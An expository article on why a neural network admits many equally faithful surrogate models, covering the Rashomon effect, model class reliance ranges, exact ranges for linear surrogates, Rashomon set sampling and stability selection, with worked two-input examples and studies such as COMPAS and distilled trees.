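# Drawing conclusions only from what all equally faithful surrogates share

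## Why one network has many equally faithful surrogates

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a body of data. The network may predict well, but nobody can tell from millions of weights why a given input led to a given output. Analysts therefore often fit a surrogate, a simpler model meant to reproduce the network's behaviour, and study it instead. A bank might approximate its credit-scoring network with a decision tree of a dozen yes-or-no questions, and show the tree to a regulator as an account of how it scores applicants.

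Other trees, or models of another kind, will usually match the network's scores about as closely as that tree does, but explain them using different features of the applicant. Anyone who presents just one of these surrogates has made a choice that the network's behaviour does not determine. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and philosophers of science have therefore looked for ways to draw conclusions from a collection of well-fitting models instead of from just one.

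### Fidelity, tolerance and attribution

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst chooses or generates a sample of inputs, runs the network on each, and fits a model from some interpretable class to the resulting pairs of input and output. The analyst fixes this class, the surrogate family, before fitting. It may contain all linear models, all decision trees up to a certain depth, or all short lists of if-then rules. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the same task as finding the surrogate g that minimises L(g, h) + λR(g), where L measures the mismatch with the network h, R penalises complexity, and λ sets how much mismatch to accept for a gain in simplicity.

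Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's, by a stated measure on a stated set of inputs. (Engineers also use the word for how accurately a simulation represents physics, according to the glossary of *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026).) For a network that sorts inputs into classes, a popular measure is the share of inputs that the surrogate and the network assign to the same class. For a network f with a numerical output and a surrogate g, a natural choice is the mean squared mismatch, the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the inputs. Dividing this by the variance of the network's output and subtracting the result from one gives R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always returns the network's average output.

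The set of inputs used to fit a surrogate matters as much as the measure of faithfulness. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, then fitted logistic regressions (linear classifiers) to that same network on circular neighbourhoods of different sizes around one point. The first input's coefficient was positive on the widest neighbourhood and negative on the narrower ones.

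A simple model seldom matches a large network exactly, so the analyst has to accept some mismatch. The tolerance, written ε, is the largest mismatch at which a surrogate still counts as faithful. Given a network f, a family G and a distribution of inputs, the set of equally faithful surrogates is

S(ε) = { g in G : E[(f(x) − g(x))²] ≤ ε },

where E stands for the average over the inputs. "Equally" is slightly generous, since members may differ in their mismatch, but all of them pass the same test. If ε lies below the best mismatch that the family can achieve, the set is empty, a point that *Can we Agree?* (2023) makes about the corresponding set of predictive models.

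Explanations drawn from a surrogate are often feature attributions, which assign each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. In a linear surrogate whose inputs share a common scale, the weights serve as attributions. For other models, researchers use methods such as Shapley values, which average what a feature adds to the output over all subsets of the other features, or permutation measures, which record how much the model's error grows when the feature's values are shuffled. Two models with similar outputs can still have different attributions. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) mentions a separate measure, "internal fidelity", for the similarity between the surrogate's attributions and those of the model it imitates.

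### Two correlated inputs

A small example, worked by hand, shows why a network can have many equally faithful surrogates. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Over these inputs its output is f(x) = x₁ + x₂, which has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. The surrogate family is the set of all linear models w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The surrogate with weights (1.4, 0.6) differs from the network by 0.4 × (x₁ − x₂). Because the two inputs mostly rise and fall together, x₁ − x₂ has a variance of only 0.2, so the mean squared error is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 and R² is about 0.992. The weights (0.6, 1.4) give the same R² but rank the inputs in the opposite order. At the input (1, 1), the network and both surrogates return 2, but the first surrogate attributes 1.4 of that to x₁ and the second attributes 0.6. Even a surrogate that uses only x₁, with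 weight 1.9, reaches an R² of 0.95.

For arbitrary weights, let s = w₁ + w₂ − 2 and t = w₁ − w₂. The mismatch is then 0.95s² + 0.05t². An error in the total weight adds nineteen times as much to the mismatch as an imbalance of the same size, so high fidelity constrains the total fairly tightly but its division between the inputs only loosely. A looser tolerance allows a larger difference between the weights. The imbalance has so little effect because the inputs are correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the weights (1.4, 0.6) would reach an R² of only 0.84.

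### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman named this phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. He was describing models fitted to data, where the target is an outcome in the world. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) gives the example of choosing five explanatory variables out of thirty for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and many of them generally come within one per cent of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and no variable appears in all three. He found the same effect in decision trees and neural networks. Removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times on three-dimensional data, with new random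 starting weights each time, produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Later authors formalized this observation as the Rashomon set, which contains all models in a class whose loss (their average prediction error) on the data is within a stated tolerance. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) include a model if its expected loss exceeds a reference model's by at most ε. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead uses a tolerance relative to the best observed loss. S(ε) is the same kind of set, but it measures error against the network's output instead of the label and uses a perfect match as the benchmark. For surrogates, the choice between an absolute and a relative tolerance can greatly change which models qualify. In the two-input example, the family contains the network's own function, so the best mismatch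 is zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so a relative tolerance would admit only the weights (1, 1).

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how far good models can disagree on real data. It compares several kinds of model fitted to a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO to predict loan default from 23 features of credit history. Logistic regression, boosted trees (a sum of many small trees) and a two-layer additive risk model all classified between 72 and 74 per cent of test cases correctly. Scrambling one feature, a measure of how much revolving credit the applicant uses, raised the loss of the logistic regression by 23 per cent and that of the boosted trees by 3 per cent, but left the loss of the additive model unchanged.

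### What changes when the target is a network

Most of this literature is about models fitted to noisy data. Rudin and colleagues limit their argument mainly to tabular problems with uncertain outcomes, such as loan default or reoffending, and they name noise as one cause of the Rashomon effect. They draw on Semenova and colleagues (2023). *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* explains how noise leads to multiplicity. Random errors in the labels make the measured loss more variable, so good results on the training data become a weaker guide to performance on new data. This leads to simpler model classes, in which a larger share of the models is nearly optimal.

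The mathematics stays the same when the network's outputs replace the labels. Vidal and Ferry point out that methods for finding optimal trees or rule lists still apply directly. But the analyst's position changes in three ways.

A network that runs without deliberate randomness always returns the same output for the same input, so its labels have no noise. If the labels in the two-input example came instead from real-world data, as x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 3.8, a statistician with 100 observations would estimate the difference w₁ − w₂ with a standard error of about 0.87. That is more than the gap between 1.4 and 0.6, so the data could not reliably distinguish equal weights from unequal ones. When the labels come from the network, its outputs at any two inputs that are not multiples of each other determine both weights exactly.

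Data for fitting are also unlimited, because the analyst can generate new inputs at will. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, distinguish the variability that comes from a finite sample of generated inputs from uncertainty in the network itself. A larger sample removes the former, but only more training data can reduce the latter. *Approximation Trees* (2018) reports an experiment that repeatedly fitted trees to one fixed random forest (a model that combines the votes of many trees). Raising the cap on generated inputs from 10,000 to 1,000,000 per node made the structure of the fitted trees markedly more stable.

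But a larger sample helps only when one surrogate is better than its rivals. Under Zhou and colleagues' formula, an analyst needs more than 2z²σ²/d² inputs to be confident that a fresh sample would favour the same surrogate again. The gap in average mismatch between the best surrogate and its rival is d, the variance of that gap from one input to the next is σ², and z depends on the required confidence. Halving the gap quadruples the required sample. Between (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4) the true gap is zero, so no sample is large enough. Zhou and colleagues handle near-ties by capping the sample size, and they concede that this can compromise stability. Finding the best surrogate also doesn't disqualify the others. More data determine S(ε) more precisely, but every surrogate whose true mismatch is below ε stays in it.

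Finally, the analyst can query the network at any input, including ones that rarely occur in the data. At (1, −1) the network returns 0, while the two surrogates return 0.8 and −0.8, so a single query shows that both are wrong there. But with a correlation of 0.9, this input lies about four and a half standard deviations out along x₁ − x₂, so it barely affects an average over ordinary inputs. Adding many such inputs to the test set would shrink S(ε). Whether that is a reasonable test depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover.

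So label noise cannot be why one network has many surrogates. The remaining causes are the tolerance, redundancy among the inputs, and the limits of the surrogate family. Even at zero tolerance, surrogates can differ in form. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that compile a random forest into a single tree with identical predictions on every input, but identical predictions do not always determine the order of the tree's tests. A tree that returns "yes" when both A and B hold can test either one first.

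This multiplicity also occurs in models trained on real data. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) trained deep networks and several tree ensembles on four datasets about people, such as census records and criminal histories. They then fitted surrogates to these models' outputs, requiring each surrogate to treat two groups more equally than the original model did. Logistic regressions with less than half the unfairness of the model they explained still agreed with more than 92 per cent of its decisions on the census data, and with more than 96, 90 and 81 per cent on the other three datasets. It is debatable whether 81 per cent counts as high fidelity, but the other figures are harder to dismiss. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) had already warned that a dishonest company could pick the most flattering surrogate from such a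 set.

### Surrogate, network and world

A statement based on a surrogate may be about the surrogate, the network, or the world that produced the network's training data. "The weight on x₁ is 1.4" is true of one surrogate, and anyone can check it by reading the weight. "The network depends more on x₁ than on x₂" is a claim about the network, and in the example it is false. "x₁ matters more for the outcome" is a claim about the world, and it also requires that the network has captured the real relationship.

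Breiman insisted that conclusions from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Anyone who reasons from a surrogate to the world makes two such inferences, first from the surrogate to the network and then from the network to the world. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, takes the Rashomon effect to imply that modellers cannot determine which model generated their data. The first inference is different, because the network's owner can examine its weights.

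Outsiders often lack that access. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. They fitted flexible models to the scores and asked how heavily such models could rely on race and sex while still predicting the scores well. To apply the answer to COMPAS, they had to assume that at least one well-performing model in their class relied on those variables exactly as much as COMPAS does. Good fit does not establish this assumption. It may not even distinguish the network a surrogate was fitted to from other models. On the census data, Aïvodji and colleagues fitted a surrogate that agreed with a deep network in 95 per cent of cases, but it also agreed with three other kinds of model in 93 to 95 per cent of cases.

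Analysts who distrust any single surrogate have four main options. They can report the smallest and largest values that an attribution takes across S(ε). They can refit the surrogate on many resamples of the inputs and keep only the features or splits that recur in a high share of the fits. They can average the surrogates or their explanations, much as Breiman suggested aggregating competing models to reduce non-uniqueness. Or they can assert only what is true of every surrogate in S(ε). In the two-input example, at a tight tolerance, they could then say that both weights are positive.

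## Reporting the range of explanations

To learn how much a network depends on a feature, an analyst can find the most and the least that any faithful surrogate could rely on it. If φ(g) is a number that describes a surrogate g, such as its weight on x₁, the explanation range runs from the smallest to the largest value of φ(g) among the members of S(ε). The analyst finds the two ends by solving two optimisation problems, minimising φ and then maximising it, while keeping the mismatch within ε. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial Order in Chaos* that this explores the set without listing its members.

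### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues worked out this approach for predictive models. Their explanatory quantity, model reliance, describes how much one model f depends on a feature, or group of features, X₁. Take two independent cases, a and b. Give the model b's values for every feature except X₁, and a's value for X₁, then measure its loss against b's outcome. The average of this loss over all such pairs is e_switch(f). With e_orig(f) for the model's ordinary average loss,

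MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f).

A reliance of 1 means scrambling X₁ leaves the loss unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the loss. Values below 1 can occur when a model uses the feature in the wrong direction.

Model class reliance is the range of MR(f) over the Rashomon set, from a minimum MCR₋ to a maximum MCR₊. If MCR₊ is low, no well-performing model in the class relies much on the feature, so modellers can drop it with little effect on performance, whichever model they choose later. If MCR₋ is high, every well-performing model in the class relies on the feature substantially. If MCR₋ is low and MCR₊ is high, the range is inconclusive, because some good models use the feature heavily and others hardly use it. The range depends only on the class, the loss and the tolerance, not on the training algorithm.

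Because a ratio is awkward to minimise directly, Fisher and colleagues find the lower end by minimising the weighted sum γe_orig(f) + e_switch(f) over the whole class. If the minimum, h, is not negative, every model whose loss is at most L has a reliance of at least h/L − γ. A search over γ finds the tightest such bound. In many classes, the minimisation is no harder than ordinary training on a larger, reweighted sample. The upper end can be much harder to compute because the objective favours models with high loss on scrambled data. Both ends are tractable for linear models with squared loss. Fisher and colleagues left the computation for neural networks as an open problem, but this matters less for surrogates because the analyst picks a simple family.

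Their study of COMPAS used records of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The models predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending from two groups of features. The authors called age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony "admissible", and race and sex "inadmissible". They used 500 cases to choose the model class and train a reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. They set ε at 10 per cent of the cross-validated loss.

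| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range over the set | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex could raise the loss of a well-performing model in this class by at most 56 per cent in the sample. Fisher and colleagues conclude that the two features play somewhere between no role and a modest one in the score, and a smaller role than the admissible features. The two ranges do not overlap in the sample, which supports the comparison for every model in the set, but the bootstrap intervals, which allow for sampling error, overlap slightly. The upper limit of 3.61 for the admissible features is the highest reliance that any model in the class can reach, however badly it predicts, because Fisher and colleagues restricted how sharply the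 models could vary. COMPAS itself might rely on the admissible features more than that.

The ratio becomes unstable or undefined when a surrogate can match the target network almost perfectly. In the two-input example, the surrogate with weights (1.4, 0.6) has a reliance on x₁ of 120, and the one with weights (0.6, 1.4) has a reliance of 25. For the network's own weights, (1, 1), the ordinary mismatch is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Fisher and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, but also discuss the difference e_switch − e_orig, which is more stable when the smallest loss is close to zero. In the example, the differences are 3.81, 0.77 and 2, respectively.

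### What the guarantee covers

A range calculated from a sample may differ from the range in the population. Fisher and colleagues prove a bound on how far the true range can extend beyond the estimated one. It requires bounded losses, and the analyst must fix the class and the reference model in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true maximum reliance is no higher than the sample maximum at a wider tolerance, plus an error term. The wider tolerance is

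ε_out = ε + 2B √( ln(3/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of cases and B is the largest gap in loss between a relevant model and the reference model on any single case. The extra allowance is there because a model that belongs in the set may do badly in the sample and narrowly miss the threshold. The matching bound holds for the minimum.

A corollary covers the best model in the class, the one with the lowest expected loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, its reliance lies between the sample minimum and maximum at a tolerance of 2B √( ln(6/δ) / 2n ), again with an error term on each side. The sample size, the confidence level and B determine this tolerance, not how much error the analyst is willing to accept. For 2,873 cases and δ = 0.05 it comes to about 0.058B. If the analyst chooses a tolerance ε freely, as with the 10 per cent in the COMPAS study, the guarantee for the best model applies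 only if ε is at least as large as the formula requires and the analyst adds the error term. Fisher and colleagues concede that the resulting intervals are too wide to be practical. They use the theorems to justify the sample range as an estimate, and the bootstrap to express its uncertainty.

The theorem covers the best model in the chosen class, not the process that generated the data or a proprietary tool whose scores the models imitate. The paper tests what happens when the class is wrong by fitting linear models to outcomes with a growing quadratic component. Its intervals were meant to contain the true function's reliance at least 95 per cent of the time. They did so up to moderate curvature, where an ordinary bootstrap of single fitted models already failed, but both methods failed under stronger curvature. The more robust intervals were about two to four times as wide as the bootstrap's.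 Larger samples generally made the errors from a wrong class worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased answer.

This last result bears directly on surrogates, where n can be as large as the analyst likes. As n grows, the sampling allowance shrinks towards zero, and the guarantee for the best surrogate narrows towards that one surrogate's reliance. In the two-input example, it would end at the weights (1, 1). A range at a tolerance of 1 per cent instead covers what all the surrogates the analyst would have accepted could show.

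Coker, Rudin and King's hacking intervals apply the same idea to statistical results in general. A hacking interval gives the range of results that an analyst could obtain through different choices within stated limits, for instance by using any model that fits almost as well as the best one. Fisher and colleagues report that Coker and his co-authors showed that the profile likelihood interval, a standard confidence interval, is a hacking interval. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the statistical model is correct, a parameter's usual 95 per cent interval runs from its smallest to its largest value among models whose average loss is within about 1.92/n of the best, where n is the sample size. That tolerance falls to a quarter when the sample quadruples, whereas the allowance in Fisher and colleagues' theorem only halves. But their theorem does not require a correct likelihood,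 and it holds in finite samples.

### The exact range for linear surrogates

Linear surrogates with squared mismatch need no search at all. Let w be a surrogate's vector of weights and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs, which have mean zero. Let w* be the weights of the best linear surrogate and m* its mismatch. Because the errors of the best surrogate are uncorrelated with the inputs, any other linear surrogate has the mismatch

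m* + (w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*).

If this is at most ε, w lies in a solid ellipsoid centred on w*. The ellipsoid is long in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the output, and short in directions where it affects the output strongly.

Many explanatory quantities are linear in the weights and have the form a·w for some fixed vector a. A single weight, a sum of weights and a difference between two weights are all of this kind. To find the extremes of a·w, substitute v = Σ^½(w − w*), which turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √(ε − m*). In the new coordinates, a·(w − w*) is the inner product of v with Σ^(−½)a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is largest when v reaches the surface of the ball in the direction of that vector, and smallest at the opposite point. The range is therefore

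a·w* ± √( (ε − m*) · aᵀΣ⁻¹a ).

If the family contains the network's own function, m* is zero and the quantity varies by √( ε · aᵀΣ⁻¹a ) on either side.

The network in the two-input example has an output variance of 3.8, so a tolerance of 1 per cent means ε = 0.038, or an R² of at least 0.99.

| Quantity | a | aᵀΣ⁻¹a | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on x₁ | (1, 0) | 5.26 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| Weight on x₂ | (0, 1) | 5.26 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
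| Sum of the weights | (1, 1) | 1.05 | 1.80 to 2.20 |
| Difference, w₁ − w₂ | (1, −1) | 20 | −0.87 to 0.87 |

Both weights are positive in every surrogate that passes, and their sum is known to within 10 per cent. But the difference can have either sign, so these surrogates cannot settle which input has the larger weight. (The ranges at other tolerances come later.)

For a single weight, aᵀΣ⁻¹a is the reciprocal of the part of that input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. Here that part is 0.19, so the weight's range extends √(0.038/0.19) ≈ 0.45 on either side of 1. Redundant inputs therefore have wide ranges even if the network uses them heavily. If the correlation were ρ instead of 0.9, with the tolerance still at 1 per cent of the output variance, each weight's range would extend √(0.02/(1 − ρ)) on either side of 1. This distance is 0.14 for uncorrelated inputs and 1 at a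 correlation of 0.98. At higher correlations, each weight could be positive or negative.

The formula also covers a measure of reliance that accounts for correlation. Ordinary scrambling pairs values of x₁ and x₂ that rarely occur together, such as (1, −1). Fisher and colleagues propose a conditional measure that scrambles X₁ only among cases with the same values of the other features, to isolate the information only X₁ provides. If the inputs in the example are jointly normal, the conditional difference in loss is 0.38w₁, so it ranges from 0.21 to 0.55 at 1 per cent. The network's own value is 0.38, compared with 2 under ordinary scrambling. Both figures are correct, so an analyst who reports a range has to state which measure it refers to.

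Because the ranges depend on ε − m*, a family that fits the network badly yields narrower ranges at a fixed tolerance than one that fits it well. If the best linear surrogate has a mismatch of 0.9 per cent and the tolerance is 1 per cent, the ranges shrink to about a third of their width at m* = 0. They are narrow only because few members of the family meet the tolerance, so it makes sense to report m* alongside any range.

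### Optimisation and sampling

Few families have such a formula. According to Laberge and colleagues, computing the Rashomon set is intractable except for linear models with squared loss. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) report in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* that Dong and Rudin used an ellipsoid to approximate the set for logistic regression. For many other families, analysts sample many models, keep those within the tolerance, and report the smallest and largest attribution found.

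The models that a sampler finds are a subset of the full set, so their range either matches the true range or understates it. A few hand-made surrogates are enough to prove disagreement. For example, the weights (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4) both pass at 1 per cent, which shows that the order of the inputs is undetermined. A sample cannot prove agreement, because the sampler may have missed a surrogate that breaks the pattern. Optimisation methods that solve a relaxed version of the problem may report too wide a range, but any agreement across that range also holds across the true one.

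The shortfall can be large when there are many features. Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 linear surrogates uniformly from the ellipsoid and records the largest weight on one feature. With two features, that weight is typically about 99 per cent of the way from the centre to the true maximum, but with thirty it is typically only a little over halfway, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ellipsoid lies far from the extreme point in any given direction. Retraining a network from different random starts has a similar weakness, and Laberge and colleagues warn that a collection of independently trained models may understate the real spread.

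Recent samplers therefore look for models whose attributions differ rather than represent the set evenly. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2026) require a sampler to accept any reference model and any loss function, and to return a small set of models with diverse attributions. In the 2024 version of this work, they keep the reference model fixed and add a layer that transforms its inputs. They then search for transformations that stay within the tolerance, which produces alternative models without retraining from scratch.

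In tests on a synthetic quadratic problem and five real datasets, the 2026 sampler found ranges of attributions as wide as those of exhaustive methods or wider, using up to about 100 times fewer models. One of the exhaustive methods, TreeFARMS, lists all near-optimal sparse decision trees, whereas the sampler works with any kind of model. A sample cannot have a wider range than a complete list of the same set, so where the sampler's range was wider, the two methods presumably covered different sets. The comparison is good evidence that the sampler is efficient, but it doesn't establish that it reached the true extremes.

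Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) argue in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* that listing every model produces redundancy, and that a representative sample is enough for many applications. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) offers some support. It compares feature rankings from the best 100 trees with rankings from at least 10,000. On 17 datasets the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.7 or higher. On the "bank" dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the large set's ranking, while the ranking from the best 100 trees reached 0.64. But these rankings summarise a whole set of trees, so they can stabilise long before the sample contains the one tree that ignores an apparently essential feature. A claim about that feature's minimum importance depends on that tree.

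Even with a complete list of models, each model's attribution is still measured with error. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) examines this error using simulated data in which the analyst does not observe every relevant variable. Intervals that accounted for uncertainty about the model, but not for error in the importance estimates, never contained all the true importances they were meant to cover. When the intervals were also corrected for that error and for the missing variable, they reached their target rate of 80 per cent. For surrogates of a network, generating more inputs reduces the measurement error but does not make up for sampling too few surrogates.

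Sampling has a clear advantage in breadth. An optimiser usually has to exploit the structure of a single model family, whereas *CASHomon Sets* (2026) searches for near-optimal models across several model classes and their settings at once. Because feature importance varies between classes, the paper questions interpreting data through just one.

### Joint constraints between features

Separate ranges can mislead readers about which explanations are possible. At 1 per cent, each weight in the running example can reach 1.45, but they can't both do so in the same surrogate. When w₁ is at its maximum, w₂ is about 0.60. A surrogate with both weights at 1.45 would have a mismatch of 0.76, twenty times the tolerance. On a plot of w₁ against w₂, the two ranges form a square, and the faithful surrogates fill only about 34 per cent of it.

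Faithful surrogates can also agree on which weight is larger even when the weights' ranges overlap. Suppose that the inputs have a correlation of −0.9 and the network computes 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. With an error tolerance of 1 per cent of the output variance, w₁ ranges from 0.99 to 1.21 and w₂ from 0.79 to 1.01. The difference w₁ − w₂ ranges from 0.15 to 0.25, so w₁ is larger in every faithful surrogate. Someone who saw only the separate ranges would conclude that either weight might be larger.

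The remedy is to optimise the quantity that the conclusion is about. An analyst comparing two features should report the range of their difference, and one interested in a group of related features should report the range of their combined weight or reliance, as Fisher and colleagues did with race and sex. Testing every pair this way leads to the partial orders of Laberge and colleagues, in which some pairs stay unranked. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly, and the 23 features in the FICO credit data already form 253 pairs.

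Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud keeps the joint information instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the cloud as recording the importance of every variable for every good model, so each model is a point with one coordinate per variable. The cloud's extent along each axis gives the separate range for that variable, and its shape shows which importances rise together and which replace one another. The whole cloud can't be viewed at once when there are more than three variables, and for most model families it has to come from a sample. For linear surrogates, the ellipsoid already contains the same information, and readers who have w*, m*, Σ and ε can calculate the range of any other combination of weights without fitting another model.

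## Stability selection for features and splits

Another way to avoid relying on a single surrogate is to refit it on many samples of inputs and keep only the parts that recur. Statisticians developed this idea for regression, where a small change in the data can alter which variables a model includes. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned it into a procedure that bounds the expected number of wrongly selected variables.

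### The procedure and its error bound

Stability selection starts from a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a list of features. The usual choice is the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The analyst draws a random half of the data without replacement, runs the lasso on it, notes which features have non-zero weights, and repeats this about 100 times. A feature's selection share is the fraction of half-samples in which the lasso selects it. If the analyst is unsure how heavy the penalty should be, they can try several values and give each feature its highest share. The stable set contains every feature whose share reaches a threshold π. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest setting π between 0.6 and 0.9, and report that results differ little within that range.

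Suppose there are p features, and the base procedure selects q of them on average from a half-sample, counting every penalty the analyst tries. Let V be the number of irrelevant features in the stable set. Under two assumptions,

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p).

With 1,000 features, an average of 20 selected and a threshold of 0.9, the bound on the expected number of irrelevant features selected is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. Under the same assumptions, a single lasso run could select up to 20 on average.

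The proof relies on splitting the data into two halves that share no cases. Under the assumptions, the probability of selecting any given irrelevant feature on one half is at most q/p, here 2 per cent, so the probability of selecting it on both halves is at most 0.0004. For a feature's overall share to reach 90 per cent, it must be selected on both halves in at least 80 per cent of the splits. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity that averages at most 0.0004 reaches 0.8 with probability at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005. Summing over at most 1,000 irrelevant features, the expected number that reach 90 per cent is at most 0.5.

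One assumption is that the base procedure does no worse than random guessing. The other, exchangeability, is more demanding. It requires the procedure to treat all irrelevant features alike, so that swapping their labels would not change their selection probabilities. This can fail when some irrelevant features are strongly correlated with relevant ones and others are not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the assumption is perhaps stronger than one would wish. But when they simulated outcomes from two real sets of predictors, for which exchangeability probably fails, the number of false selections stayed close to the intended limit.

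They also tried the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, with the expression levels of 4,088 genes as features and vitamin B2 production as the outcome. They shuffled all but six genes across the samples, which removed any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome. A lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes. The four genes with the highest selection shares were all unshuffled. With a "randomised lasso", which also varies the penalty on each feature at random, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

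Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, dropped both assumptions by changing how the half-samples are drawn. Their method, called complementary pairs stability selection, repeatedly splits the data into two disjoint halves and runs the base procedure on both. They recommend 50 pairs, but their bound holds for any number, even one, and for any base procedure. The bound covers the features that the base procedure selects from a half-sample with probability at most θ. The expected number of these features in the stable set is at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number in a single run. With θ = 0.02 and π = 0.9 the factor is 1/40, so an expected 20 in a single run again becomes at most 0.5 in the stable set.

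The figure is the same, but it now counts features that the procedure rarely selects, not irrelevant ones. Shah and Samworth argue that one can't expect more than this, since the result depends on the base procedure. Their bound doesn't cover an irrelevant feature that the lasso selects nearly every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example with 200 features, of which only the first two matter and the third is correlated with both. Once those correlations exceed 0.5, the lasso always includes the third feature, so resampling alone cannot remove it. Their randomised lasso selects it much less often. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding random noise to the features at several levels, and extends Shah and Samworth's bound to selection shares averaged over those levels.

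Worst-case bounds also cause analysts to miss features. Shah and Samworth derived sharper bounds by assuming a plausible shape for the distribution of selection shares, which allows a lower threshold. On gene-expression data from 62 samples of colon tissue, with a limit of 0.5 rarely selected genes, the analysis kept an average of 1.1 genes under the original bound and 5.1 under the sharper one. The error in telling tumours from normal tissue fell from about 22 to 16 per cent.

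### Splits in distilled trees

Stability selection uses halves of a fixed dataset because statisticians often cannot collect more data. An analyst with access to a network can instead use it to label new inputs and check whether a new sample would produce the same surrogate. In *Approximation Trees*, Yichen Zhou, Zhengze Zhou and Giles Hooker build this check into the fitting of decision trees. The check is particularly important for trees because changing an early split affects every split below it.

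At each node, their algorithm compares candidate splits, each consisting of a feature and a cut-off value. It scores them by the Gini index, which measures how mixed the classes remain after the split, so a lower score is better. Suppose the best split beats a rival by a gap Δ on n inputs. On a fresh sample of the same size, the gap would be roughly normal with mean Δ and variance 2σ²/n, where σ²/n is the gap's sampling variance. The variance is doubled because chance affects both the observed gap and the new one. The p-value is the probability that the new gap has the opposite sign, in which case the rival would win. The algorithm adds up the p-values for all the rivals to get an upper bound on the probability of a different choice.

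If the p-value is above the target α, the algorithm labels more inputs. The z-score of the gap grows with the square root of the sample size, so the required sample is

n′ = n (z_α / z_p)²,

where z_p and z_α are the normal quantiles for the current p-value and the target. With 10,000 inputs and a p-value of 0.2, z_p is 0.842. Reaching 0.05 requires a quantile of 1.645, which means about 38,200 inputs. Because the gap is only an estimate, the algorithm may have to increase the sample several times. If it reaches a cap set by the analyst, it takes whichever split is ahead.

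Zhou, Zhou and Hooker trained a random forest on each of eight datasets and fitted 100 trees to each forest with this method. They set α to 0.1 and the cap to 500,000 inputs per node. For comparison, they fitted 100 trees, each on a single generated sample nine times the size of the training data. They counted two trees as identical only if both used the same features and cut-off values.

| Dataset | Different trees, single sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Copies of the most common adaptive tree |
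|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 |

A tree can be unreliable even when each of its splits is reliable. A full tree with five levels of splits has 31 of them, and if each had an independent 95 per cent chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur only about 20 per cent of the time. On six of the eight datasets, the whole tree recurred more often than that. On the depression data, which cover 836 patients and 88 questions, the most common tree reaches a prediction after at most five questions and agrees with the forest in 90 per cent of cases. Some of its splits still needed the full 500,000 inputs. The authors suggest that the best splits were hard to tell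 apart because there were so many questions and answers to choose from.

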